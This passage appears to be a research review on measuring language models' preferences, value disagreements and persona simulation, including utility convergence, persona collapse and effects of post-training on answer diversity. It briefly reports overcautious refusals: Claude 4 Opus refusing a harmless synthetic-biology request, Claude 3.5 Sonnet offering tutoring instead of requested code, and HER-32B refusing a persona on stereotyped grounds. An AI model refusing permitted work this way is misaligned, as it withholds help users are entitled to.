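where Φ (phi) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 0.6 and the model should choose the first outcome 73 percent of the time.

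The utilities fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent for random choices.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared the utilities of different models. The better two models scored on a general knowledge test, the more similar their utilities were. They call this "utility convergence" and suggest that it comes from overlapping training text. This convergence would mean that the most capable models differ less in their preferences than weaker ones do.

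But the similarity could also rise because stronger models answer with less noise. Suppose the true preferences of any two models correlate at 0.9. The measured correlation would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if half the variance in each model's measured utilities were noise, and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 if 5 percent were. Less noise could therefore nearly double the measured similarity without the preferences becoming more alike. This probably explains some of the rise, because Mazeika and colleagues found that smaller models' choices were less consistent. Correcting each correlation for noise would show how much convergence remained.

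The outcomes also make a high correlation easy to achieve, because they include an asteroid that devastates the Earth and a gift of $500,000, which almost any competent respondent would rank at opposite ends. People's rankings might therefore correlate highly too, but the study has no human rankings to compare. For political questions, Mazeika and colleagues compared models with more than 30 politicians and party averages, using Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the politicians. Most models clustered closely together, but this shows only that they were closer to one another than to one model's simulations of politicians.

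### Disagreement when values conflict

Models from different developers often disagree when a request forces them to choose between two reasonable values. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write more than 300,000 such requests. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve its IT costs. A model must either do as the user asks or protect the company from a bad decision.

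Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied to every request. For each of the two values in conflict, Claude 4 Opus wrote descriptions of seven possible replies, from one that strongly opposed the value (0) to one that strongly favored it (6), and then matched each real reply to the closest description. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on whichever value gave the higher figure. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the result if six models score 2 and six score 5.

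At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Their responses followed consistent patterns by developer.

| Developer's models | Values they expressed more often |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity |
| OpenAI's models | Efficiency, professional and technical excellence |
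| Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI) | Emotional depth, critical thinking |

Other values showed no clear pattern by company. For example, some models expressed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as others. Models from the same company also disagreed with each other. After removing similar scenarios, the researchers found 26,295 with high disagreement among OpenAI's five models and 20,790 among Anthropic's five.

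Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet departed from the other models most often, for opposite reasons. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, Grok 4 named one and argued for them. When a student asked for code to sort a list of numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered instead to teach the student to write it.

One cause of disagreement may be unclear or conflicting instructions from developers. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three language models judge whether replies followed it. A majority of the judges found that all five OpenAI models broke the Model Spec in 1.1 percent of randomly chosen scenarios, compared with 5.1 percent of the scenarios where the five models disagreed most. In some of these cases, one rule required the model to help and another required it to refuse. However,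 the judges often disagreed with each other.

Some of the disagreement comes from safety filters rather than the models' own priorities. Claude 4 Opus, which ran with an extra filter for dangerous biology, refused a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan. It also scored all the replies, including its own, which may have affected the differences between developers.

These results seem to conflict with utility convergence, but both can be true. If two models' utilities correlate at *r* and follow bell curves, the share of randomly chosen pairs of outcomes on which they make opposite choices is

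arccos(r) / π,

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.9 gives 14 percent and a correlation of 0.95 gives 10 percent. If a researcher instead picks pairs that one of the models finds almost equally good, the share approaches 50 percent. Two models can thus agree on nearly everything in a broad list and still disagree on close conflicts, which are the cases the stress test looked for. Its figures do not show how often models disagree in everyday use, or whether people would disagree more about the same requests.

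### Problems with forced choices

When a model is forced to choose between two outcomes, its answer can reflect a preference for the label A or B as well as for an outcome. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose A regardless of which outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose B. The researchers interpret this as indifference, because averaging the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, made the utilities fit better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models had a bias towards one label.

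*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) provides a way to see why the two explanations are hard to separate. When a model answers with a single letter, it gives each letter a score before choosing, and those scores determine the probabilities in the same way as utilities do in a standard economic model of choice. At temperature 1, if the score for A exceeds the score for B by *s*, the probability of A is

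1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose a model favors outcome *x* by 0.5 and the label A by 2. When *x* is labelled A, *s* is 2.5 and the model chooses *x* 92 percent of the time. When *x* is labelled B, A leads by 1.5 and the model chooses *x* only 18 percent of the time. The average is 55 percent, but it would be 62 percent without the label bias. If the label bias were 5 instead of 2, the average would be 50.3 percent, and the model would look almost indifferent even though it prefers *x*.

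Researchers who can see the scores can avoid this problem by averaging the lead of *x* over the other outcome across the two orders. In this example the leads are 2.5 and −1.5, so the average recovers the true preference of 0.5. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that several models made coherent choices about the economic content. Most of their failures came from features of the question that should not have mattered.

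Forced choices also hide whether a model would give a neutral answer if allowed. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, with pairs drawn from 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. A model could pick one, call them equal or say that it depended. The last two, neutral answers made up 48.2 to 100 percent of responses, depending on the model. A ranking from forced choices may therefore largely reflect weak preferences.

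Mahajan and colleagues also ranked each model's values from its forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas, and compared that ranking with the one from the abstract questions. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both the dilemmas and the questions, but about 0.7 when it could answer the abstract questions neutrally. When models could also be neutral about the dilemmas, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many of them, partly because so few decisive answers remained.

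A model that answers neutrally may still have a preference. "It depends" is a sensible answer to an abstract question about truthfulness and privacy, and many people would probably give it. But models also differ in how often they choose a side, and a forced choice hides that difference. Some, such as the Llama models, usually still chose a side when they could answer neutrally, while Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models were neutral about nearly all the dilemmas.

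In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to slightly different outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, ranging from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. For example, if it chooses the fourth version over a statement 50 percent of the time, it should choose the fifth over that statement at least as often. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test across all seven versions.

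| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made all three models more coherent, but the largest was not the most coherent. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated how coherent models' preferences are, and that coherence does not simply grow with capability. The evidence on size is limited because all three models come from one family.

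The test is strict in that a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model passes if it rejects all seven every time, because its choices never go down. The models score far above what random choices would produce, so they have some consistent preferences. But if a small improvement to an outcome can make a model less likely to choose it, two models with similar utilities on a fixed list of 500 outcomes may not agree as well on new ones.

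## Models told to play 1,144 different people

A model that answers as itself shows only one of the characters it can play. Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents need many characters who differ as people do. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao and colleagues gave eight models 1,144 invented profiles and found that personas with very different profiles often gave similar answers. They call this loss of variety "persona collapse".

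Each persona combined 26 attributes, such as age, occupation, religion and hobbies, with a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. Xiao and colleagues drew 2,000 random combinations and discarded 856 as incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models, four general-purpose and four with extra training for role-play, then answered a 44-item Big Five inventory as each of the remaining 1,144 personas. For comparison, 2,058 people in the United States had answered the same inventory.

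### Coverage, evenness and dimension

Xiao and colleagues treat each respondent's answers as a point in a space with 44 axes, one per item, and describe the resulting cloud with three measures.

Coverage is the share of the human range that the personas reach. Each person has a neighbourhood whose radius is the distance to their *k*-th nearest other person, and coverage is the proportion of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one persona. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a single trait, and *k* is 1, so every radius is 1. Three personas at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 fall within the neighbourhoods of the people at 2, 3 and 4, so coverage is 0.6. But the personas' standard deviation is only 0.08, compared with 1.41 for the people. Coverage can therefore be fairly high even when the personas vary very little.

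The Hopkins statistic measures how evenly the personas are spread over the region they occupy. It compares two sets of distances: from random locations in the region to the nearest persona, and from randomly chosen personas to their nearest fellow persona. The formula is

H = sum of distances from locations / (sum of distances from locations + sum of distances from personas).

Suppose four personas are at 1.0, 1.1, 4.9 and 5.0, so each is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour. Random locations at 2 and 3 are 0.9 and 1.9 from the nearest persona, which adds up to 2.8. The same sum for two of the personas is 0.2, so H is 2.8 / (2.8 + 0.2), or 0.93. If the personas are evenly spaced at 1.00, 2.33, 3.67 and 5.00, the same two locations give an H of 0.27. Personas scattered at random give about 0.5.

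The third measure, local dimensionality, estimates in how many independent ways neighbours differ. Doubling the distance from a point takes in twice as many neighbours if the points lie along a line, four times as many on a plane and about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions. In many dimensions, therefore, a point's nearest neighbours are nearly all the same distance away. If *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the distances to the *k* nearest neighbours, the estimate is

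dimensions = −1 / (average of ln(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ)),

where the average runs over all the neighbours except the furthest. Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1.3 dimensions, while distances of 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 give 7.9.

### Most crowds were clustered and flat

| Respondents | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Local dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
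| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

The clearest gap between the models and people is in the number of dimensions along which similar individuals differ. Seven of the eight models had about 5 to 7, compared with 14 for people.

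People score 1.00 on coverage by definition, because everyone's neighbourhood contains their nearest fellow human. This exaggerates the gap between people and models, since a fresh sample of people would score lower. The new sample would miss someone's neighbourhood if that person's *k* nearest neighbours in the two samples combined all came from the original one. With 1,144 new people, the chance of this is about (2,058 / 3,202)ᵏ, so they would score about 0.36 if *k* is 1 and 0.89 if *k* is 5. Qwen3-4B's 0.80 is not far from the second of these scores, though most of the other models are well short of it.

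MiniMax-M2-Her would look like the most successful model if coverage were left out. Its crowd is evenly spread and has more dimensions than the human one, but it reaches only 6 percent of the human neighbourhoods. Much of its variety is probably noise, since a crowd that answered all 44 items at random would also be evenly spread and have many dimensions. Its personas' scores correlated only 0.41 with their assigned trait levels, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for the other models. When it wrote three self-introductions for each persona, differences between personas accounted for 17 percent of the variation in features such as vocabulary and hedging.

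Some of the 14 human dimensions may also reflect noise rather than personality, because people misread items and answer carelessly. Models tend to answer more consistently, which explains part of the difference between 14 and 5.

The profiles could explain much of the clustering. Each gave one of three levels for each of five traits, which makes 243 (3⁵) possible combinations, so on average nearly five personas shared each one. A model that used only these trait levels and ignored the other 21 attributes would produce up to 243 clusters of similar answers, which would differ in about five ways. Most of the models did something close to this. They still failed to use the whole profile, but profiles without stated trait levels might produce less clustered answers.

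Xiao and colleagues tested random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas and found that the models' coverage and dimensions rose only slightly as the number of personas grew. If a model gives the same few patterns of answers for many different profiles, most new profiles will repeat patterns it has already produced.

### Training for role-play

Coverage fell at every step of role-play training that Xiao and colleagues examined, although training models to stay in character might be expected to make the characters more distinct. It dropped from 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, the same model after further training on characters from literature. CoSER-Llama-8B answered 3, the neutral option, 83.7 percent of the time.

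Qwen3-32B's coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after training on example role-play, and to 0.38 in HER-32B, which was also trained with rewards. The reward training raised the number of dimensions from 4.6 to 6.8, so the simulated people varied in more ways but resembled real people less. The split between the two stages is approximate because Xiao and colleagues trained the intermediate model themselves to imitate the first stage of HER-32B's training.

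The amount of collapse also depends on the task. When the personas also judged 131 moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B had the most dimensions of any model (45.3). Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on personality, gave all 1,144 personas the same answer to 17 of the dilemmas. There were no human answers to the dilemmas, so it's unclear which model was closer to people.

Xiao and colleagues tested no base models and no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The personas came from several countries, but the human respondents all came from one. Xiao and colleagues argue that a more diverse human sample would be harder for the models to cover and would widen the gap between models and people. The effect is probably small, since differences between countries account for less than 2 percent of the variance in people's personality scores.

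### Huge differences between groups that are nearly uniform

Collapse seems to conflict with another of Xiao and colleagues' results, that personas assigned a high level of a trait scored far higher on it than personas assigned a low level. The usual measure of such a gap is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Five of the eight models had an average *d* between 7.7 and 13.7. Big Five differences between groups of people usually have a *d* between 0.1 and 0.5, and researchers call a *d* of 2 "huge".

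A small spread within each group is enough to produce such figures. Two averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4 points, so a *d* of 13.7 requires a standard deviation of 0.29 or less within the groups. That is much smaller than in ordinary groups of people.

The human figures of 0.1 to 0.5 are also the wrong comparison because they come from groups such as men and women, whereas Xiao and colleagues sorted personas by the trait itself. If a trait follows a bell curve and people are sorted by their own scores, the top and bottom thirds differ by a *d* of 4.1. The table compares this case with three invented ones. The second row has an overall standard deviation of 0.7.

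| Groups compared | Lower average | Higher average | Standard deviation within groups | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary groups of people | 2.85 | 3.15 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Bottom and top thirds of people | 2.24 | 3.76 | 0.37 | 4.1 |
| Personas with the same averages but less spread | 2.24 | 3.76 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Personas with the same spread but more extreme averages | 1.30 | 4.70 | 0.37 | 9.2 |

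Qwen3-4B (4.2) and CoSER-Llama-8B (4.1) match the second row almost exactly. Sorting people by an earlier questionnaire would give a lower *d*, because the two sets of scores would not correlate perfectly. If the correlation were 0.8, *d* would be 2.4. The five most extreme models exceed both figures, but *d* alone cannot show whether their averages were too far apart or their groups too uniform.

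*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the size of a shift from how alike the agents in each group were. When GPT-4o agents were told to be disagreeable, a measure of how they communicated shifted by a *d* of −12.39. The standard deviations were 0.042 for the ordinary agents and 0.037 for the disagreeable ones, so the actual shift was about 0.49. With a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group, the same shift would give a *d* of about 2. The shift was real, since the two groups did not overlap, but *d* was so large mostly because the agents within each group were so alike.

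The same arithmetic affects simulated experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review, reports that effects in simulations correlate with those in human experiments but are larger on average. It also reports that several studies found less variance in models' answers than in people's. When effects are measured in standard deviations, this lower variance would partly explain why they are larger.

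### Stereotypes in survey answers

When models simulate survey answers, they also make people within a demographic group more alike and the groups more different from each other. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views account for about 10 percent of the variance in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variance in models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5 percent for people and up to 67 percent for models.

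These are shares of each group's own variance, so they can rise even if the differences between political camps don't. If the variance is 0.10 between camps and 0.90 within them, politics accounts for 10 percent. If the variance within camps shrinks to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the share becomes 0.10 / 0.15, or 67 percent. But *Answering the persona, not the person* measured the differences against human variance and still found them exaggerated, so the models seem to exaggerate the differences between camps and also make members of each camp more alike.

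Both would follow if a model gives every persona the answer it estimates is most likely for someone of that description. Here are two invented questions.

| | Group A says yes | Group B says yes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, people | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Question 1, most likely answer for everyone | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Question 2, people | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Question 2, most likely answer for everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

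The same tendency makes groups that differ modestly on the first question differ completely, and it erases the difference between groups on the second. On both questions, all members of a group give the same answer.

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found similar behaviour when it prompted each persona separately. In 85 percent of cases, the share of personas choosing the most popular option was at least 15 percentage points higher than with an alternative method that starts from the population's distribution of answers. The personas' answers were most concentrated when a scenario had one obviously sensible response, and least concentrated when it involved a trade-off.

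Politics accounted for at most 0.5 percent of the variance in Xiao and colleagues' moral dilemmas. They told the personas to judge as impartial observers, which may have led the models to ignore politics. Whether a model exaggerates or erases a difference between groups therefore depends on the question and on how closely the model associates that question with the group.

### More detailed descriptions

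*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that describing personas in more detail can make them more alike inside the model. The researchers started with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background one at a time. The model answered the same questions as each persona, on topics such as advertising and lifestyle. For each persona, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text), then measured the distances between these averages.

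| Attributes in the description | Qwen-72B, post-trained | Qwen-72B, base |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 14.38 | 9.13 |
| + education | 7.55 | 7.13 |
| + decision-making style | 6.33 | 6.89 |
| + background | 5.90 | 5.97 |

The average distance fell by 59 percent in the post-trained model and 35 percent in the base model. One caption in the study gives 9.79 instead of 5.90 for the most detailed personas, which would still be a large drop. Longer descriptions did not cause the drop. When the researchers expanded the description from 15 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,050 without changing the attributes, the average distance rose from 14.6 to 15.4.

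Dilution may explain part of the fall. If each attribute pushes the activations in its own direction and the model averages the pushes, going from two equally strong attributes to five would shrink distances to √(2/5), or 63 percent, of their original size. The base model's distances shrank by about that much, to 65 percent, but the post-trained model's shrank to 41 percent.

Distances between activations are only indirect evidence about answers, so Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues checked whether groups of people who disagree strongly also disagree when models simulate them. The correlations between real and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 to 0.30 across political opinions, moral dilemmas and ratings of websites. Because the researchers deliberately picked only pairs of groups that disagree strongly, a high correlation was harder to obtain, even for a good simulation.

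Models also use some details much more than others. When Xiao and colleagues' personas introduced themselves, 89 percent mentioned their gender and 86 percent their country, but only 30 percent mentioned their age and 23 percent their social class. HER-32B refused to play one persona, partly on the grounds that high neuroticism and low agreeableness were unsuitable for an accountant. Some real accountants have these traits, so refusing to play them leaves a type of person out of the simulated population.

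*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about detail, using one model, DeepSeek-V3. It compared how average Big Five scores change with age in simulated and real people. The distance between the simulated and real curves was 70.25 for ordinary generated profiles, 51.21 for profiles written like characters in a novel, and 23.75 for characters from published fiction.

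However, these curves are averages, so they show little about how much people of the same age differ. Besides differing in detail, fictional characters have more flaws and conflicts than the generated profiles did, and that alone could bring the averages closer to people's.

A second experiment by Bai and colleagues fits better with persona collapse. They gave five personas the same test 300 times each, with a full profile and a shortened one. For the two most similar personas, a clustering program barely separated the results with the short profiles (a score of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but separated them almost perfectly with the full ones (0.92). The distance between their average scores rose only from 2.00 to 2.57. Mainly, each persona's repeated answers became more alike. More detail can therefore make personas easier to recognise and increase *d* without adding much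 variation to the population.

### Softening extreme traits

Some kinds of people are missing from simulated populations because models tone them down. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a short yes-or-no personality questionnaire. For each set, the models described a person who would answer that way, then answered the questionnaire as that person. In two further conditions, the researchers changed the original answers so that everyone scored the maximum of 6 on neuroticism in one and on psychoticism (a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour) in the other.

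| Model | Neuroticism after an input of 6 | Psychoticism after an input of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.00 | 5.51 |
| GPT-4o | 5.96 | 4.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.91 | 4.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.05 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.94 | 2.75 |

Scores that start at the maximum can only fall, so any error looks like softening. But three models kept neuroticism almost exactly at 6 and still lowered psychoticism, which suggests that they resist playing antisocial characters more than anxious ones. The models could have softened the characters when describing them or when answering as them. The original answers came from a model simulating students, so the experiment does not compare the personas with real people.

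Changing one trait also changed other attributes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 3 percent of the personas non-binary with the original answers and 97 percent with maximum psychoticism. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to being non-binary in people, and warn that the models may be reproducing a harmful stereotype. When a model links attributes this way, a population of personas can include many kinds of people but still lack most of the combinations of attributes found in real life.

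### Digital twins

Researchers can also build a "digital twin" by giving a model a real person's earlier answers, rather than an invented profile, and having it predict that person's answers to new questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins of the same 2,058 people whose answers Xiao and colleagues used for comparison. The twins varied much less than the people did, and on most tasks the correlation between a twin's answers and the matching person's was below 0.30.

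Zhang and Ma also report that the twins' errors pulled towards the middle: they guessed too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. This is weaker evidence of a narrow spread than it seems. If *r* is the correlation between twins and people, the slope of the error against the human answer is

slope = *r* × (twins' standard deviation / people's standard deviation) − 1.

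With a correlation of 0.3, the slope is −0.7 even if the twins vary as much as people, and −0.85 if they vary half as much. The slope is therefore negative whenever the prediction is imperfect and the twins vary no more than people do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) instead measures spread directly, as the ratio of the two standard deviations, and measures the correlation separately.

Good predictions should have a ratio below 1, because a forecaster who knows little about someone makes smaller errors on average by staying close to the mean. If the best available predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.3, their standard deviation should be 0.3 times that of the answers. Twins that vary less than the people they imitate can therefore be reasonable for predicting individuals but misleading as a picture of the population.

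Matching the spread of people's answers can conflict with matching each individual. Zhang and Ma adjusted the twins' answers so that each option was as common as it was among people, and the correlations with the real individuals fell. Suppose 100 twins all answer 3, while 25 of the real people answered 2, 50 answered 3 and 25 answered 4. The adjustment has to change 25 of the twins' answers to 2 and 25 to 4, but nothing in the answers indicates which ones, so it restores the spread by adding noise. A different adjustment, which corrected the average error on each item, removed most of the difference in average trait scores but hardly changed the correlations.

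### Choosing personas to match a population

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, tried to correct the simulated population by choosing which personas to include. They had a model write more than 160,000 short descriptions of real people, based on their blog and social media posts. Another model answered a Big Five inventory as each persona, and the researchers compared its answers with those of one million people.

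They then gave each persona a weight,

weight = density of people with similar answers / density of personas with similar answers.

If 30 percent of people and 10 percent of personas give a certain pattern of answers, those personas get a weight of 3. If 10 percent of people and 40 percent of personas give it, the weight is 0.25. The researchers kept the 70 percent of personas with the highest weights. They then used optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least total change, to favor personas whose answers were close to the human ones. They drew 5,000 personas from the result.

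The table gives the mismatch with the human distribution, averaged over three models and four measures of distance. Lower is better.

| Simulated respondents | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| No persona, temperature 0 | 1.15 |
| No persona, temperature 1 | 0.92 |
| Personas invented by GPT-4o | 0.42 |
| Best of six existing persona collections | 0.38 |
| Personas based on real posts, before selection | 0.264 |
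| Personas based on real posts, after selection | 0.186 |

Selection reduced the mismatch by 29 percent. Basing the personas on real people's writing seems to have helped at least as much, since even the unselected pool did better than every existing collection. Raising the temperature made much less difference than giving the model personas.

The improvement hardly carried over to other questions. On three psychological questionnaires that were not used in the selection, the mismatch fell by 5 percent, from 0.239 to 0.226. Two personas with similar Big Five answers can respond quite differently to other questions, so a set of personas that matches a population on one questionnaire may not match it on another.

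Selection also did little to bring the relationships between traits closer to those in people. Hu and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of traits for people and for personas, then averaged the absolute differences. Across the Big Five and the other three questionnaires, the average difference fell only from 0.379 to 0.365. For the Big Five alone, it was still 0.42 after selection, as large as the gap between no correlation and a clear positive one.

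The selection compared whole patterns of answers, so it could in principle have corrected these relationships too, but only by changing how common each pattern was. If 5 percent of people are both highly anxious and very outgoing, and the model never answers that way for any persona, no choice of personas will add such people to the simulation.

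## Base models and the assistants trained from them

Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so their study cannot show whether personas lack variety because of the text models learn from or the training that makes them assistants. Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions point mostly to post-training as the cause, although base models already strongly favor some answers. Post-training also changes which answers a model favors, and a method that restores variety does not necessarily reverse that change.

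### Predicting what people did

The broadest comparison is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026). They compiled Psych-201, a dataset of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses, covering areas such as risky choice, memory, moral judgement and language. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, people had to press E for real words such as "seaplane" and R for invented ones such as "westscheme".

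Given the transcript up to each response, a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p* is the probability it assigned to what the person did, its score for that response is the negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30, so a lower score is better. Here are three invented models predicting the responses of ten people, seven of whom press E and three R.

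| Model | Probability of E | Average negative log-likelihood | Responses guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 0.70 | 0.61 | 7 of 10 |
| Too certain | 0.95 | 0.93 | 7 of 10 |
| Favors the wrong key | 0.40 | 0.79 | 3 of 10 |

The second model scores 0.051 for each E and 2.996 for each R, which averages (7 × 0.051 + 3 × 2.996) / 10 = 0.93. It does badly because it puts nearly all its probability on E, even though E is the best guess.

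Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In almost every direct comparison, the post-trained model was worse at predicting people than its base model. The average effect (Cohen's *d*) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects were consistent across model families and sizes, but small. If the scores follow bell curves, a *d* of 0.14 means that a random score from the reasoning model is worse than a random score from the base model about 54 percent of the time.

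The gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models has also grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations. Binz and colleagues report this trend only for Qwen.

The main results come from plain transcripts, without the chat layout that assistants normally receive. The assistants did even worse with that layout, so the unfamiliar format does not explain the gap.

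Binz and colleagues also told the models about each participant, including age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and it was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. One reason may be that the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which could reveal more about them than their age or nationality does. The result is therefore weaker evidence about simulated surveys, where a model may have only the description.

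### Too certain or wrong

In experiments with a fixed set of choices, Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models guessed fewer of people's responses correctly than their base models did. Being too certain, like the second model in the table, can't be the only reason they predict people badly, because it wouldn't change the number of correct guesses. Some of the models' most likely answers must have changed, as in the third row.

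This rules out excess certainty as the only cause, but it could still account for a large part of the gap. To find out how large, a researcher could adjust each model's temperature until it predicted people's answers as well as possible. That would correct the excess certainty without changing which answer is most likely.

The gap was largest for experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, assistants are less humanlike partly because they make fewer human mistakes. Most of these experiments measure performance or choices rather than personality, so they are indirect evidence about dispositions.

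### Training on human choices

Further training can also make a model more humanlike. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people and the predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people better on tasks that were not in its training data, with an average effect of 0.28 (standard error 0.10).

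Centaur improved because its training minimised the negative log-likelihood of human responses. If 70 percent of people press E, the model minimises this measure by giving E a probability of 0.70, so the training teaches it how often people choose each option. Training that rewards only the best answer does not reward a model for reproducing the choices of the other 30 percent.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data. Training lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's average score on participants it had not seen from 0.731 to 0.528, so the typical probability it gave to a person's actual choice rose from 48 to 59 percent. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one on Psych-101, but only three did on 18 unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201.

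Oh and Gobet tested critics' suggestion that such models merely continue patterns in a person's earlier choices. They hid the content of what participants saw and the feedback participants received, but left the choices visible. This removed 75.7 percent of the models' gain from training, so the models were using much more than the earlier choices.

### How rewards concentrate answers

Most assistants go through some form of reward training. The model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone makes a model's distribution of answers collapse. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and training maximises

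average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / original probability),

where both averages are over the new model's answers and β (beta) is the penalty weight. The second average is called the KL divergence, and it is 0 if nothing has changed.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from answer B to answer A must bring no further benefit. The move gains the difference between their rewards, and it costs β times the difference between their values of ln(new / original). Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

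new odds of A over B = original odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β).

The same holds for every pair of answers, so each answer's new probability is its original probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof.

Suppose a base model gives answer A 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the penalty β is 0.5. The weight of A becomes 0.6 × e² = 4.43 and the weight of B stays at 0.4, so the new shares are 4.43 / 4.83 and 0.4 / 4.83, or about 92 and 8 percent. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance is the product of the two shares, which falls by about two thirds, from 0.24 to 0.08. The table shows the results for other penalties, rewarded answers and starting points.

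| Before (A / B) | Rewarded answer | β | After (A / B) | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | A | 0.5 | 92 / 8 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 60 / 40 | A | 2 | 71 / 29 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 60 / 40 | B | 0.5 | 17 / 83 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 90 / 10 | B | 0.5 | 55 / 45 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

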